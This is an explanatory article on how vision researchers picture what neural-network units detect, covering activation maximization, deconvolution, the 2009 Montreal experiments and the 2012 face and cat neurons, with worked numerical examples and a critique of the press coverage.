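# Activation maximization and deconvolution: how vision researchers pictured what neural networks detect, and how feature visualization grew from it

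## Units, activations and the ways to picture them

Activation maximization and deconvolution are two methods computer-vision researchers use to picture what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Such a network takes in a photograph and returns a label, for example "school bus". It does this with hundreds of thousands of small computing elements, and training, rather than a person, determines what each one detects. Activation maximization computes an image that makes one chosen element respond as strongly as possible. Deconvolution starts from an existing photograph and traces an element's response back to the parts of the photograph that caused it. A group at the Université de Montréal introduced activation maximization in 2009, and two researchers at New York University applied deconvolution to large image classifiers in 2013. Google researchers later developed activation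 maximization further under the name feature visualization.

The model for this work came from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while an electrode recorded from its visual cortex, and they found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call an image that makes a cell fire this strongly its preferred stimulus. Later experimenters found cells that responded strongly to faces, and one that responded strongly to the actress Halle Berry, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field. A physiologist can only keep showing images and recording responses, whereas someone who studies an artificial network can read all of its internal numbers and calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the response.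 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, also drew the comparison with the brain and conceded that studying single units has limitations in both.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A neural network processes these numbers with units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is a single number, the unit's activation for that image. In most image networks since 2012, the function is the rectifier, or ReLU, written max(0, *x*), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

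Units are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take pixels as inputs, and those in each later layer take the activations of the layer below. In a convolutional network, most layers slide a small block of weights, called a filter, across the layer below and compute a weighted sum at every position. The units that apply the same filter at different positions form a channel, or feature map, and their activations show where in the image the filter detected its pattern. Because these units share weights, a picture of one can usually stand for the whole channel.

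AlexNet, for example, is a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort images into 1,000 classes. It has about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, in five convolutional layers followed by three "fully connected" ones, where every unit takes input from the entire layer below. A combination of such networks won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its top five for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the later work on picturing what networks detect used AlexNet or a similar network. Convolutional networks remain central to computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformer,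 according to the *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 weights. Each filter produces one unit at each of 55 by 55 positions, giving the layer 290,400 units. All units from the same filter share its weights. Stanford's CS231n lecture notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, calculate that this sharing reduces the layer's weights and biases from over 105 million to 34,944.

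Some convolutional layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a channel (3 by 3 in AlexNet). The next layer can then detect a pattern without depending much on its exact position. Pooling discards the smaller activations and the ReLU discards the size of every negative sum, so nobody can recover the image simply by running the network backwards. Units in each successive layer also depend on a wider patch of the image. The fifth layer of an AlexNet-type network has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units, and a unit near the top depends on almost the entire image.

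The last layer has one unit per class, and its activations are the class scores. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probability of class *c* is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), with the sum running over all classes *k*.

To picture a class, researchers can look for an image that raises either its raw score or its probability, and the choice matters. If there are only two classes, both with a score of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. If the second score falls to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.88, although its own score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the raw scores, because a class can have a high probability merely because the image contains nothing that suggests the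 other classes. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image computed to raise the score for "hartebeest" will probably raise the score for "impala" too, perhaps even higher, since the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is distinctive about hartebeests.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Most of the methods depend on the gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly.

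The lecture slides *Understanding How ConvNets See* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018) use a network small enough to work through by hand. For example, the image could be a row of three pixels with values 3, 4 and 6. One filter, with weights −1 and +1, slides across it and responds to brightening from left to right. The filter gives −3 + 4 = 1 on the first pair of pixels and −4 + 6 = 2 on the second. Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and max pooling keeps the larger one, 2.

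The gradient of that output with respect to the three pixels is (0, −1, +1). The first pixel has no influence because pooling discarded its pair's value. Darkening the middle pixel or brightening the last one raises the output. A step of 0.1 in this direction changes the image to 3, 3.9 and 6.1 and raises the output from 2 to 2.2. Enough such steps will turn any starting image into one that excites the unit. But each gradient is valid only near the image it was computed for. If the first pixel drops from 3 to 1, the first pair gives 3, pooling keeps that value instead, and the gradient becomes (−1, +1, 0).

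Training uses the same calculus, but it keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's labelling errors. (In the toy network, the derivatives of the original output with respect to the two weights are 4 and 6, the values of the winning pixels.) A researcher who computes an image freezes the weights and changes the pixels to raise one activation, without using labels. In both cases the computer finds the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output down. The software for training a network therefore already contained most of what researchers needed to compute images.

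### Why the first layer is easy and the others are not

A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour value of each pixel in its patch, so researchers can print the weights as a small colour image. That image also shows what most excites the unit. Before the ReLU, the unit's response is the weighted sum **w**·**x**, which equals the length of **w** times the length of **x** times the cosine of the angle between them. Among all patches **x** of equal length, the sum is therefore greatest when **x** points the same way as **w**, meaning that the patch is a scaled copy of the filter. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are mostly striped edges at various angles and widths, along with some blobs of colour. They look much like the patterns that Hubel and Wiesel found to excite cells in the cat's visual cortex.

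Second-layer filters cannot be displayed this way. In AlexNet, a second-layer filter has weights for 48 channels at each of 5 by 5 positions, and 48 channels cannot be shown as red, green and blue. A more basic problem is that the ReLU and pooling between the layers make the unit's response a non-linear function of the pixels. Which pixels matter, and in which direction, depends on the image, as in the toy network, so there is no fixed pattern of pixel weights to print. One early shortcut was to draw a second-layer unit as a blend of the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it. Erhan and colleagues objected that this skips the non-linear steps, and that nobody knows how many filters to include. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) remarked in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that displaying features was common practice but mostly stopped at the first layer.

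### Three routes to a deeper unit

The most obvious way around the problem is to show the unit a great many images, as the physiologists did. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and keeps those with the highest activations, very often the top nine. Each of these top-activating photographs is a real image of the kind the network was built for, and each did excite the unit, but they don't show why. If they all show a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack an image that would settle the question.

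The nine photographs that activate a channel most strongly can also mislead by being too much alike. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a fifth-layer channel whose top nine photographs suggested that it detected dog faces. When the researchers fed the network other images, the channel also responded to flowers, which appeared in none of the nine. A longer list of photographs would help, but it would be harder to work out what they all have in common.

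Activation maximization does away with the collection. The researcher starts from random pixels or a blank image and repeats the small step

**x** ← **x** + ε · ∂a/∂**x**,

where *a* is the unit's activation, **x** the image and ε the step size, until the activation stops rising. In principle the resulting synthetic image can pull apart things that always occur together in photographs. If only the branch matters, nothing in the procedure calls for a bird. It can also turn up a preference that no photograph in the collection would have revealed.

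Almost all possible pixel grids look like nothing recognizable, and some of them excite units very strongly. An unconstrained search therefore tends to end in what Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks": extreme pixel values, repeated fragments without any overall arrangement, and high-frequency patterns, meaning fine, rapidly alternating texture. To get a legible image, researchers add an image prior, a rule or a trained model that steers the result towards what natural images look like. Even with a prior, following the gradient leads only to a nearby peak of the activation. A unit that responds to several different things may have several peaks, and one synthetic image shows one of them.

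The remaining route is to project the unit's activation back onto a single photograph that excites it. The deconvnet, the New York University procedure, does this by sending the activation down through the layers to the pixels. The plain gradient can also be used, by marking the pixels with the largest gradient as the ones that matter. This route is the best suited to the bird and the branch. Zeiler and Fergus show a channel whose top photographs seem to have little in common, but the projections pick out the grass behind the objects. However, a projection cannot show anything about a stimulus that is missing from its photograph, and someone has to choose that photograph, usually from the top nine, a list that may have gaps. The plain gradient has a further weakness, which Guerzhoy and Zhang explain with kittens. A pixel can count in favour of a kitten in one position and against a kitten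 in another, and the two effects may cancel, leaving an influential pixel with a gradient near zero.

### What to ask of a picture

The methods show different things, so a reader first needs to know what a given picture depicts. It may depict a peak response or the response to one photograph, and the response may be that of a unit, a whole channel or a class score. Two pictures of the same unit can therefore differ greatly and both be correct.

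For most of this history, the researchers who made the pictures also judged them, by eye. Erhan and colleagues said they had no objective measure for comparing their methods. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues compared the results of seven methods and still called the comparison subjective. The usual standard was visual plausibility, meaning that people could recognize something in the picture or that it looked natural. That standard is reasonable for pictures meant for people, but it can conflict with showing accurately what the unit detects, since an unnatural-looking high-frequency pattern may excite the unit more than any plausible image does.

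The hardest thing to establish is what besides the unit could have produced the picture. With top-activating photographs, it might be the make-up of the collection, and with a projection, it might be the photograph itself. With a synthetic image, it is most likely the prior, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a stronger prior carries a greater risk of misleading pictures. Suppose an image computed for the class "bell pepper" shows one whole, glossy pepper. The network may have learned the shape of a pepper, or it may have learned only the shiny green skin, which is often enough to tell peppers from the other 999 classes, and the prior may have supplied the rest.

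## Activation maximization in Montreal, 2009

Erhan and colleagues published activation maximization in June 2009 as Technical Report 1341 of the computer science department at the Université de Montréal. They used small networks trained on unlabeled images, three years before AlexNet. At the time, researchers compared such networks by error rate and by pictures of their first-layer filters. The Montreal group wanted pictures of the higher layers too, and a method that would work on any network with computable gradients.

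### Two networks trained without labels

Before 2006, nobody knew an efficient way to train a densely connected network with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues then found that it helped to train the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, on unlabelled data, before adjusting the whole network with labelled examples. The first stage is called unsupervised pre-training, and in 2009 deep learning still largely relied on it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, measured its benefit on handwritten digits, repeating the training with up to 400 different sets of random starting weights. With pre-training, the error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers (those between input and output) rose from one to four. Without it, the error rose after two layers, and they could not get five-layer networks to train properly. Researchers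 later came to prefer random starting weights to pre-trained ones, as *Design Exploration of Hybrid CMOS-OxRAM Deep Generative Architectures* (2018) mentions.

The Montreal group studied two kinds of pre-trained network. The deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each with a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units. Given an image **x**, hidden unit *i* switches on with probability

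P(h(i) = 1 | **x**) = sigmoid(c(i) + Σ W(i, j) · x(j)), with the sum running over all pixels *j*,

where c(i) is the unit's bias, the W are weights, and sigmoid(*a*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A matching formula uses the same weights in the other direction and gives the probability of each pixel from the hidden units. Once a machine has learned to model the images, its hidden activations become the data for the next machine, and the group stacked three. Because the weights work in both directions, a deep belief network can also generate new images from the top down.

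The stacked denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct images from damaged copies. During training, the computer sets a random selection of pixels to black or white, calculates a layer of hidden activations from the damaged image, and uses those activations to produce a reconstruction. It then changes the weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Further layers learn in the same way from the activations of the layer below. This network had no procedure for generating images, so a method that relied on generation could not be used on both networks.

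### The algorithm

Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the input a unit responds to most is a good first description of what the unit does. They wrote the search for it as

**x*** = arg max *a*(**x**), over all images **x** with ‖**x**‖ = ρ,

where *a* is the unit's activation and ‖**x**‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. By activation they meant the unit's weighted sum plus bias, before the sigmoid. The sigmoid always rises with that sum, so the best image is the same either way, but its slope is nearly zero for large sums and would leave the search with little gradient to follow.

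The computer solves the problem approximately, in five steps:

1. Set each pixel to a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Change the image by a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

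The group ran this nine times for each unit, starting from a different random image each time, and kept the result with the highest activation. One step size worked for all the units in a layer. The fixed norm was the only constraint (image priors came later), so pixels could take values that no real image has. When the group forced pixel values in the digit images to stay between 0 and 1, the results got worse.

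A first-layer unit shows why the image's norm is fixed. Suppose an image has two pixels, the unit has weights 3 and 4 and no bias, and the norm ρ is 1. The image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best image is (0.6, 0.8), which is the filter (3, 4) divided by its length, and it gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The algorithm approaches this image quickly. From (1, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step reaches 4.56, and further steps approach 5. Without the rescaling, the activation could grow without limit, since (6, 8) gives 50 and (60, 80) gives 500.

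For a unit in a higher layer, different starting points may lead to different peaks. In that case, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the peaks, keeping the highest or displaying them all.

### Adding up filters

The group compared the new algorithm with two other ways of picturing a unit. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had already used one of them in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007). They trained a deep belief network, with 400 units in the first layer and 200 in the second, on 14-by-14-pixel patches of natural photographs. They then drew each second-layer unit as a sum of first-layer filters, weighting each filter by its connection to the unit. Many of the sums looked like contours, corners or junctions of edges.

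This suited their network because they had trained it to keep most units inactive most of the time, and most of its second-layer weights were very small. A few filters therefore accounted for most of each sum. As evidence besides the pictures, they fed the network pairs of lines at various angles, which other researchers had shown to macaques while recording from visual area V2. In the network, 17% of the second-layer units responded most to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the monkeys' cells and 2% of the units in an ordinary deep belief network, which wasn't trained to keep its units inactive.

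The Montreal group had to choose the number of filters for its own networks by eye and settled on 100. It also worked out when the sum should match the result of activation maximization. By the chain rule, the gradient for a second-layer unit is the same sum of filters, except that each term is multiplied by the slope of the corresponding first-layer unit's sigmoid. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and 1 to two first-layer units with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weighted sum is (2, 1). For an all-zero image, both slopes are 0.25, so the gradient is (0.5, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the sum. For the image (4, 0), the first unit is close to its maximum and its slope is about 0.018. The gradient is then about (0.035, 0.25), which points almost entirely towards the second filter. The two methods therefore agree when the first-layer units stay away from the flat ends of the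 sigmoid and the omitted filters have small weights.

### Sampling with a unit clamped on

The other competing method was new and worked only for deep belief networks. The researcher fixes, or clamps, the chosen unit at 1. The computer then alternates between that unit's layer and the layer below, drawing random on-or-off states for each from the probabilities the network has learned. After every 100 rounds, it passes the states down to the pixels to produce an image. Many such images show what the network generates when the unit is on, and their average summarizes them. Hinton's group had done something similar in 2006 by clamping the label of a digit. The new method has almost no settings to choose, but the random draws can get stuck among similar images and miss others.

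Bayes' rule connects clamped sampling with activation maximization:

P(h = 1 | **x**) = p(**x** | h = 1) · P(h = 1) / p(**x**).

Sampling mostly produces images that are common when the unit is on (those with high p(**x** | h = 1)). Activation maximization looks for the image with the highest value of the left-hand side, which depends on how much *more* common an image is when the unit is on than it is overall. If the network generates nearly the same image every time the unit is on, both methods find that image. Otherwise they can find different ones. Suppose image A makes up 50% of the images the network generates overall and 60% of those it generates with the unit on, while image B goes from 1% to 5%. Clamped sampling will mostly produce A. But A is only 1.2 times as common with the unit on, while B is five times as common, so B activates the unit more.

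Erhan and colleagues found that the sampled digits and their averages looked like training examples, whereas activation maximization produced something closer to parts of images. They thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because a whole sampled digit also reflects the other units that are on. They regarded the methods as complementary. Activation maximization produces a feature, and people must decide which examples fit it, while sampling produces examples from which people must work out the common feature.

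Researchers are still trying to produce images that both look natural and strongly excite a unit. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that activation maximization searches for a single peak in activation and can end up far from any natural image. They instead sample many images from a distribution proportional to p(**x**) · exp(β · *s*(**x**)), where p(**x**) is the probability of **x** among natural images and *s*(**x**) is the unit's activation. When β is zero, the samples are ordinary natural images, and raising β shifts them towards images that excite the unit more.

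### One pattern from nine starts

The experiments used two sets of greyscale images. The first had 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly distorting digits from the standard MNIST collection. The second had 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. The group trained both kinds of network and computed images for units in the second and third layers.

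The main result was that most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the group, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or each unit's response had a single dominant peak on these data. With only one such peak, one picture would characterize a unit well.

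They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit, since an image that excites every unit would reveal little about any of them. They fed each unit's pattern into the network and recorded how strongly every other unit responded, scaling the results so that units that respond to almost anything would not dominate. The highest values in the resulting table lay along the diagonal, which showed each unit's response to its own pattern. Most patterns were therefore largely specific, at least relative to the other patterns in the table.

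Some of the third-layer images for digits resembled digits but did not quite match any. For the natural patches, the second layer of the deep belief network gave striped gratings and small edge-like patterns, and the autoencoder's upper layers had units for corners. The deep belief network's first-layer filters for natural patches lacked the neat, localized edges that researchers expected, and the group admitted that it might have dismissed the network as a bad model on that evidence. The second-layer images, however, showed recognizable structure.

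In the 2010 paper, Erhan and colleagues used the method to study what happens during training. In a pre-trained network for digits, the first layer seemed to detect strokes, the second parts of digits and the third whole digits. Another 7.5 million training steps with labels hardly changed the pictures, and most of the change was in the third layer. In a network without pre-training, the second and third layers were much harder to interpret. These results fitted their view that pre-training puts a network in a region of parameter space that it rarely leaves during later training.

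The group made all of these comparisons by eye in 2009, which bothered them. For the same units, activation maximization gave the sharpest patterns, the filter sums seemed to capture only parts of those patterns, and the averaged samples nearly always looked like digits. The group found the sharp patterns more interesting but conceded that they had no objective measure to support that preference. Feeding the pictures back into the network and comparing activations would not have settled the question, because activation maximization specifically searches for pictures that produce high activations. Numerical tests did exist for other properties. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, also from 2009, measured how far learned features keep responding when an image is transformed, and found that deeper layers of autoencoders tolerate more complex changes.

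Both of the Montreal checks remain in use. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) computed images for a model that predicts activity in the human brain, using five random starts for each of seven brain areas. The five images for each area were of the same kind but differed in layout. Those for the face area had eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements, although Bladon and Bent had replaced one of the five with the clearest face they had ever obtained. In their cross-activation table, five of the seven images excited their own area more than any other. The V2 image excited V1 slightly more than V2, and the V3 image excited V4 considerably more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179), even though the procedure, unlike the one from 2009, penalized activity elsewhere in the brain.

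### The breakdown at 20 by 20 pixels

Erhan and colleagues then tried natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and different starting points no longer led to the same peak or produced a single pattern. Clamped sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit fell into many different groups and their average was meaningless. The researchers concluded that both methods had probably worked on the digits and the smallest patches only because those data were so simple, and that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images got larger.

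The 20 by 20 patches have more varied content than the digits or the 12 by 12 patches. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, and a patch of 12 by 12 pixels has room for little more than an edge or a corner. A slightly larger patch can hold several edges in many arrangements, and a unit that accepts more than one arrangement can have a peak for each. The number of pixels alone cannot explain the difference in results, because the method worked on digits, which have 784 pixels, while a 20 by 20 patch has only 400. The photographs that AlexNet-type networks process have about 155,000 colour values and show whole scenes.

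The agreement between the nine starts was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that random starts often converge to similar images even in large networks, where individual units certainly do respond to different things. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune demonstrated this range of responses in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) by starting from averaged photographs instead of noise. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters according to the network's own activations, then began each search from the average of 15 photographs near the centre of a cluster. For the class "grocery store", the searches produced images as different as rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Random-noise images are all much alike, so the nine searches may have started close enough together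 to reach the same local maximum.

Some of the variety may be left over from the starting images, since a search that starts from a blurred shopfront may end with a shopfront for that reason alone. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) made variety a goal of the search itself. They computed a batch of images together, looking for ones that all excite the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. Even in the early layers of VGG-19, another large image network, they found units that respond to clearly distinct images. Some responded almost equally to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bands fell, so any single best image for such a unit shows the stripes in an arbitrary position. Results can also vary when the starting image stays the same. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs from the same noise image, with the same settings, that produced similar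 but not identical pictures.

Even when a unit's activation has only one peak, an image of that peak doesn't show how quickly the activation falls in each direction. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a method that finds the best image, approximates the activation around it with a quadratic function, and changes the image in the directions that reduce the activation least. One unit, whose best image was a small striped edge, kept responding when the edge moved, turned or changed size. Units with random, untrained weights sometimes had striped best images too, but the changes they tolerated were usually incoherent. Someone who saw only the best images might have mistaken an untrained unit for a trained one. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that in higher layers the tolerated changes are too complex for a quadratic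 approximation.

Erhan came to much the same view of the single image. The 2010 paper still reports that most random starts lead to nearly the same pattern, but adds that one image per feature "does not do justice" to a non-linear unit, because it doesn't show the full set of patterns that excite the unit. In a talk on the same research, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan described new tools for visualizing the range of inputs over which an upper-layer unit stays active.

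The 2009 report suggested applying the method to convolutional networks so that it could handle larger images. Lee and other colleagues were already building such a network. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* presents a network for full-sized images whose three layers learned edges, parts of objects and whole objects. However, the next prominent use of activation maximization was on a very large autoencoder that Le and colleagues described in 2012, as Simonyan and colleagues note.

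## The face and cat neurons of 2012

Activation maximization reached the newspapers in June 2012 through a blurred picture of a cat's face. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, had computed the picture for one unit of a very large network they had trained on unlabelled video frames. The group, from Stanford and Google, wanted to know whether a unit that responds to one kind of object can arise without labels showing which images contain that object. Some neuroscientists suspect that the brain has such cells, informally called grandmother neurons. Le and colleagues reasoned that if a network could learn one from unlabelled images, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

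### A billion weights and ten million frames

The training set had 10 million colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. Faces were common in it but far from dominant. When the group ran a standard face-detection program on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels, it found a face in fewer than 3% of them.

The network was a sparse autoencoder. Like the Montreal autoencoder, it learned to reconstruct its input, but from intact images rather than damaged ones. It had three identical stages, each with three layers:

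1. In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over a patch of the layer below (18 by 18 pixels in the first stage).
2. In the pooling layer, each unit takes the square root of the summed squares of a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of filter units. If two filters give 3 and −4, the pooled value is 5, and it is still 5 if they give −4 and 3. As with max pooling, small shifts in the image therefore make little difference.
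3. The contrast normalization layer subtracts the average activity of the surrounding units and divides by its overall strength.

Units at different positions did not share weights, as they do in a convolutional network. That brought the total to about 1 billion weights, at a time when other large networks had around 10 million. For each image **x**, training reduced the quantity

‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + 0.1 · Σ p(j), with the sum running over all pooling units *j*,

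where **x̂** is the reconstruction and p(j) is a pooling unit's activation. The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The second is small when most pooling units are nearly inactive, hence "sparse". Each stage had its own version of this quantity, and the group trained all three together. The work took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

### Searching for the best unit

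The network was trained without labels for faces or cats, so the group needed labeled images to test whether any unit had come to respond to them. It assembled a test set of 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, the group found the lowest and highest activation on these images and tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between, counting an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold. It scored each unit by the accuracy of its best threshold and reported the unit with the highest score.

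That unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Someone who answered "no face" every time would get 64.8%, because that is the share of images without a face. The group then repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces among 28,409 images, and with photographs of human bodies, keeping the same proportions so that the 64.8% baseline still applied. The main results are below. (For cats and bodies, the paper's text and its main table differ by a few tenths of a point.)

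| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit, trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

A search like this will always find some unit that beats the baseline by luck, because it picks the best of many units at the best of 20 thresholds and scores it on the same images used to pick it. But the same search on the untrained network, with random weights, gained only one or two points over the baseline, so luck cannot explain much of the result.

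The linear filters were a harder test. The group used 100,000 random patches from the training images as templates and scored every test image by its similarity to each one. The best template closed more than half of the gap between the 64.8% baseline and the face unit's accuracy, so part of the face test could be solved by comparing images with a single patch. Templates were much less accurate on cats and bodies, where the trained units outperformed them by about as much as on faces.

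In the most telling control, Le and colleagues used the face-detection program to remove every frame in which it found a face, then retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. The original unit's selectivity must therefore have come largely from the faces in the videos. The group did not report a matching experiment without cats.

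A Stanford team that included Andrew Ng, a leader of the original project, repeated the work on just three machines with graphics processors. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights and found units that reached 88.2% on faces, 80.2% on upper bodies and 73.0% on cats. The best units in an untrained network scored about the same as the baseline. The team was surprised to find that the best units in a larger network, with 11 billion weights, were less selective, reaching only 69.4% on cats.

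Researchers later disagreed about whether a network needs training to have face-selective units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports an average of 250 such units among the 43,264 in the fifth layer of networks with random weights. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a stricter procedure, choosing units on one set of images and checking them on another. They found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in all 36 trained networks they examined. In 20 untrained networks, no units met their main criterion, and those that met a looser one did not reliably stay selective on the new images. The 2012 group had no second set of images, but its comparison with random weights also suggested that training was necessary.

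### What the pictures added

Le and colleagues used two methods to check that the face unit responded most strongly to faces. They collected the 48 test images that activated it most, and they ran activation maximization with the norm of the image fixed at 1, much as the Montreal researchers had done. They expected the methods to fail in different ways, since the top test images might reflect noise and the search might stop at a local peak. The computed image looked like a face, and those for the other two units looked like a cat's face and a human body. They took the pictures as confirmation that the network had learned these concepts.

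The photographs add little to the accuracy figures because they come from the same test set used to choose the unit. More than a third of that set was faces, so 48 images picked at random would include about 17 faces. The top photographs for the body unit are all black and white because the body test set was.

Nearly all of a unit's top images can show one class even though the unit does not respond to some other images of that class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer for which 59 of the top 60 images show monarch butterflies. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch images in the collection.

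The computed image is better evidence because no test photograph went into it. The accuracy alone doesn't show what in the cat images raised the activation. It might have been fur, or a round object in the middle of the frame. The computed image shows that a pattern resembling a cat's face strongly excites the unit, and no image prior was used that could have supplied the likeness.

But the image does not show how many real cats excite the unit, or whether something quite different also excites it, as happens with what researchers now call polysemantic neurons. The group also published no computed images for the untrained network or for the one trained without faces, so it is hard to judge how face-like a picture can look when its unit is not especially selective.

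The group also tested how well the face unit's response tolerated changes to the image. It shifted and rescaled ten face images, and used ten separate sequences of faces turning away from the camera. The average response held up well, which neither kind of visualization could have shown.

### The cat in the newspapers

Markoff (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* that the network had taught itself to recognize cats. "It basically invented the concept of a cat," Jeff Dean of Google, who led the project with Ng, said in the article. The researchers had chosen the unit with the help of 10,000 labelled cat faces and then run a separate optimization to produce the picture, but Markoff wrote that the "Google brain" had assembled a dreamlike image of a cat, as if the network had drawn it from memory. Ng gave NPR a more accurate account, quoted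 in Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*, in which he said cats were "one thing we happened to look for and found".

Neither Markoff's article nor Google's own announcement gave the cat unit's accuracy. In the announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote only that one unit had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. Clark's Wired story, *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, reported 74.8% but left out the 64.8% baseline, so readers could easily have thought the network recognized three cats out of four. Clark also wrote that the network kept identifying objects on backgrounds designed to confuse it. The paper describes no such test, and its experiments with altered images involved only the face unit.

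Many reports also mentioned a 70% improvement in object recognition, which came from a whole network rather than from the cat unit alone. The group added classifiers on top of a network of the same type and trained all of it with ImageNet labels. It reached 15.8% accuracy on about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. Dean and Ng credited the gain to unlabelled images. However, the same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and used only labelled images, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without unlabelled data.

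The comparison with the brain was popular too. Markoff reported that the scientists thought they had developed a "cybernetic cousin" of what happens in the visual cortex, though Ng called one version of the analogy "loose and frankly awful". Later measurements support Ng's caution. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared their trained networks with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 515 photographs. The average response of the brain's face area followed almost the same pattern in everyone, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.32 lower for even the best network's face-selective units.

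### Is "cat neuron" a fair name?

The published accuracy is not enough to determine how many cats the unit picks out. On the cat test, 74.8% means about 2,840 more correct answers than someone would get by always answering "no". The unit could achieve that by exceeding its threshold for 2,840 of the 10,000 cats and no other images, or for 8,000 cats and 5,160 other images. In the second case, if only one image in a hundred showed a cat, the same threshold would produce about 35 false alarms for every cat found. The range is narrower for the face unit, which must pick out at least 48% of the faces to reach its accuracy of 81.7%.

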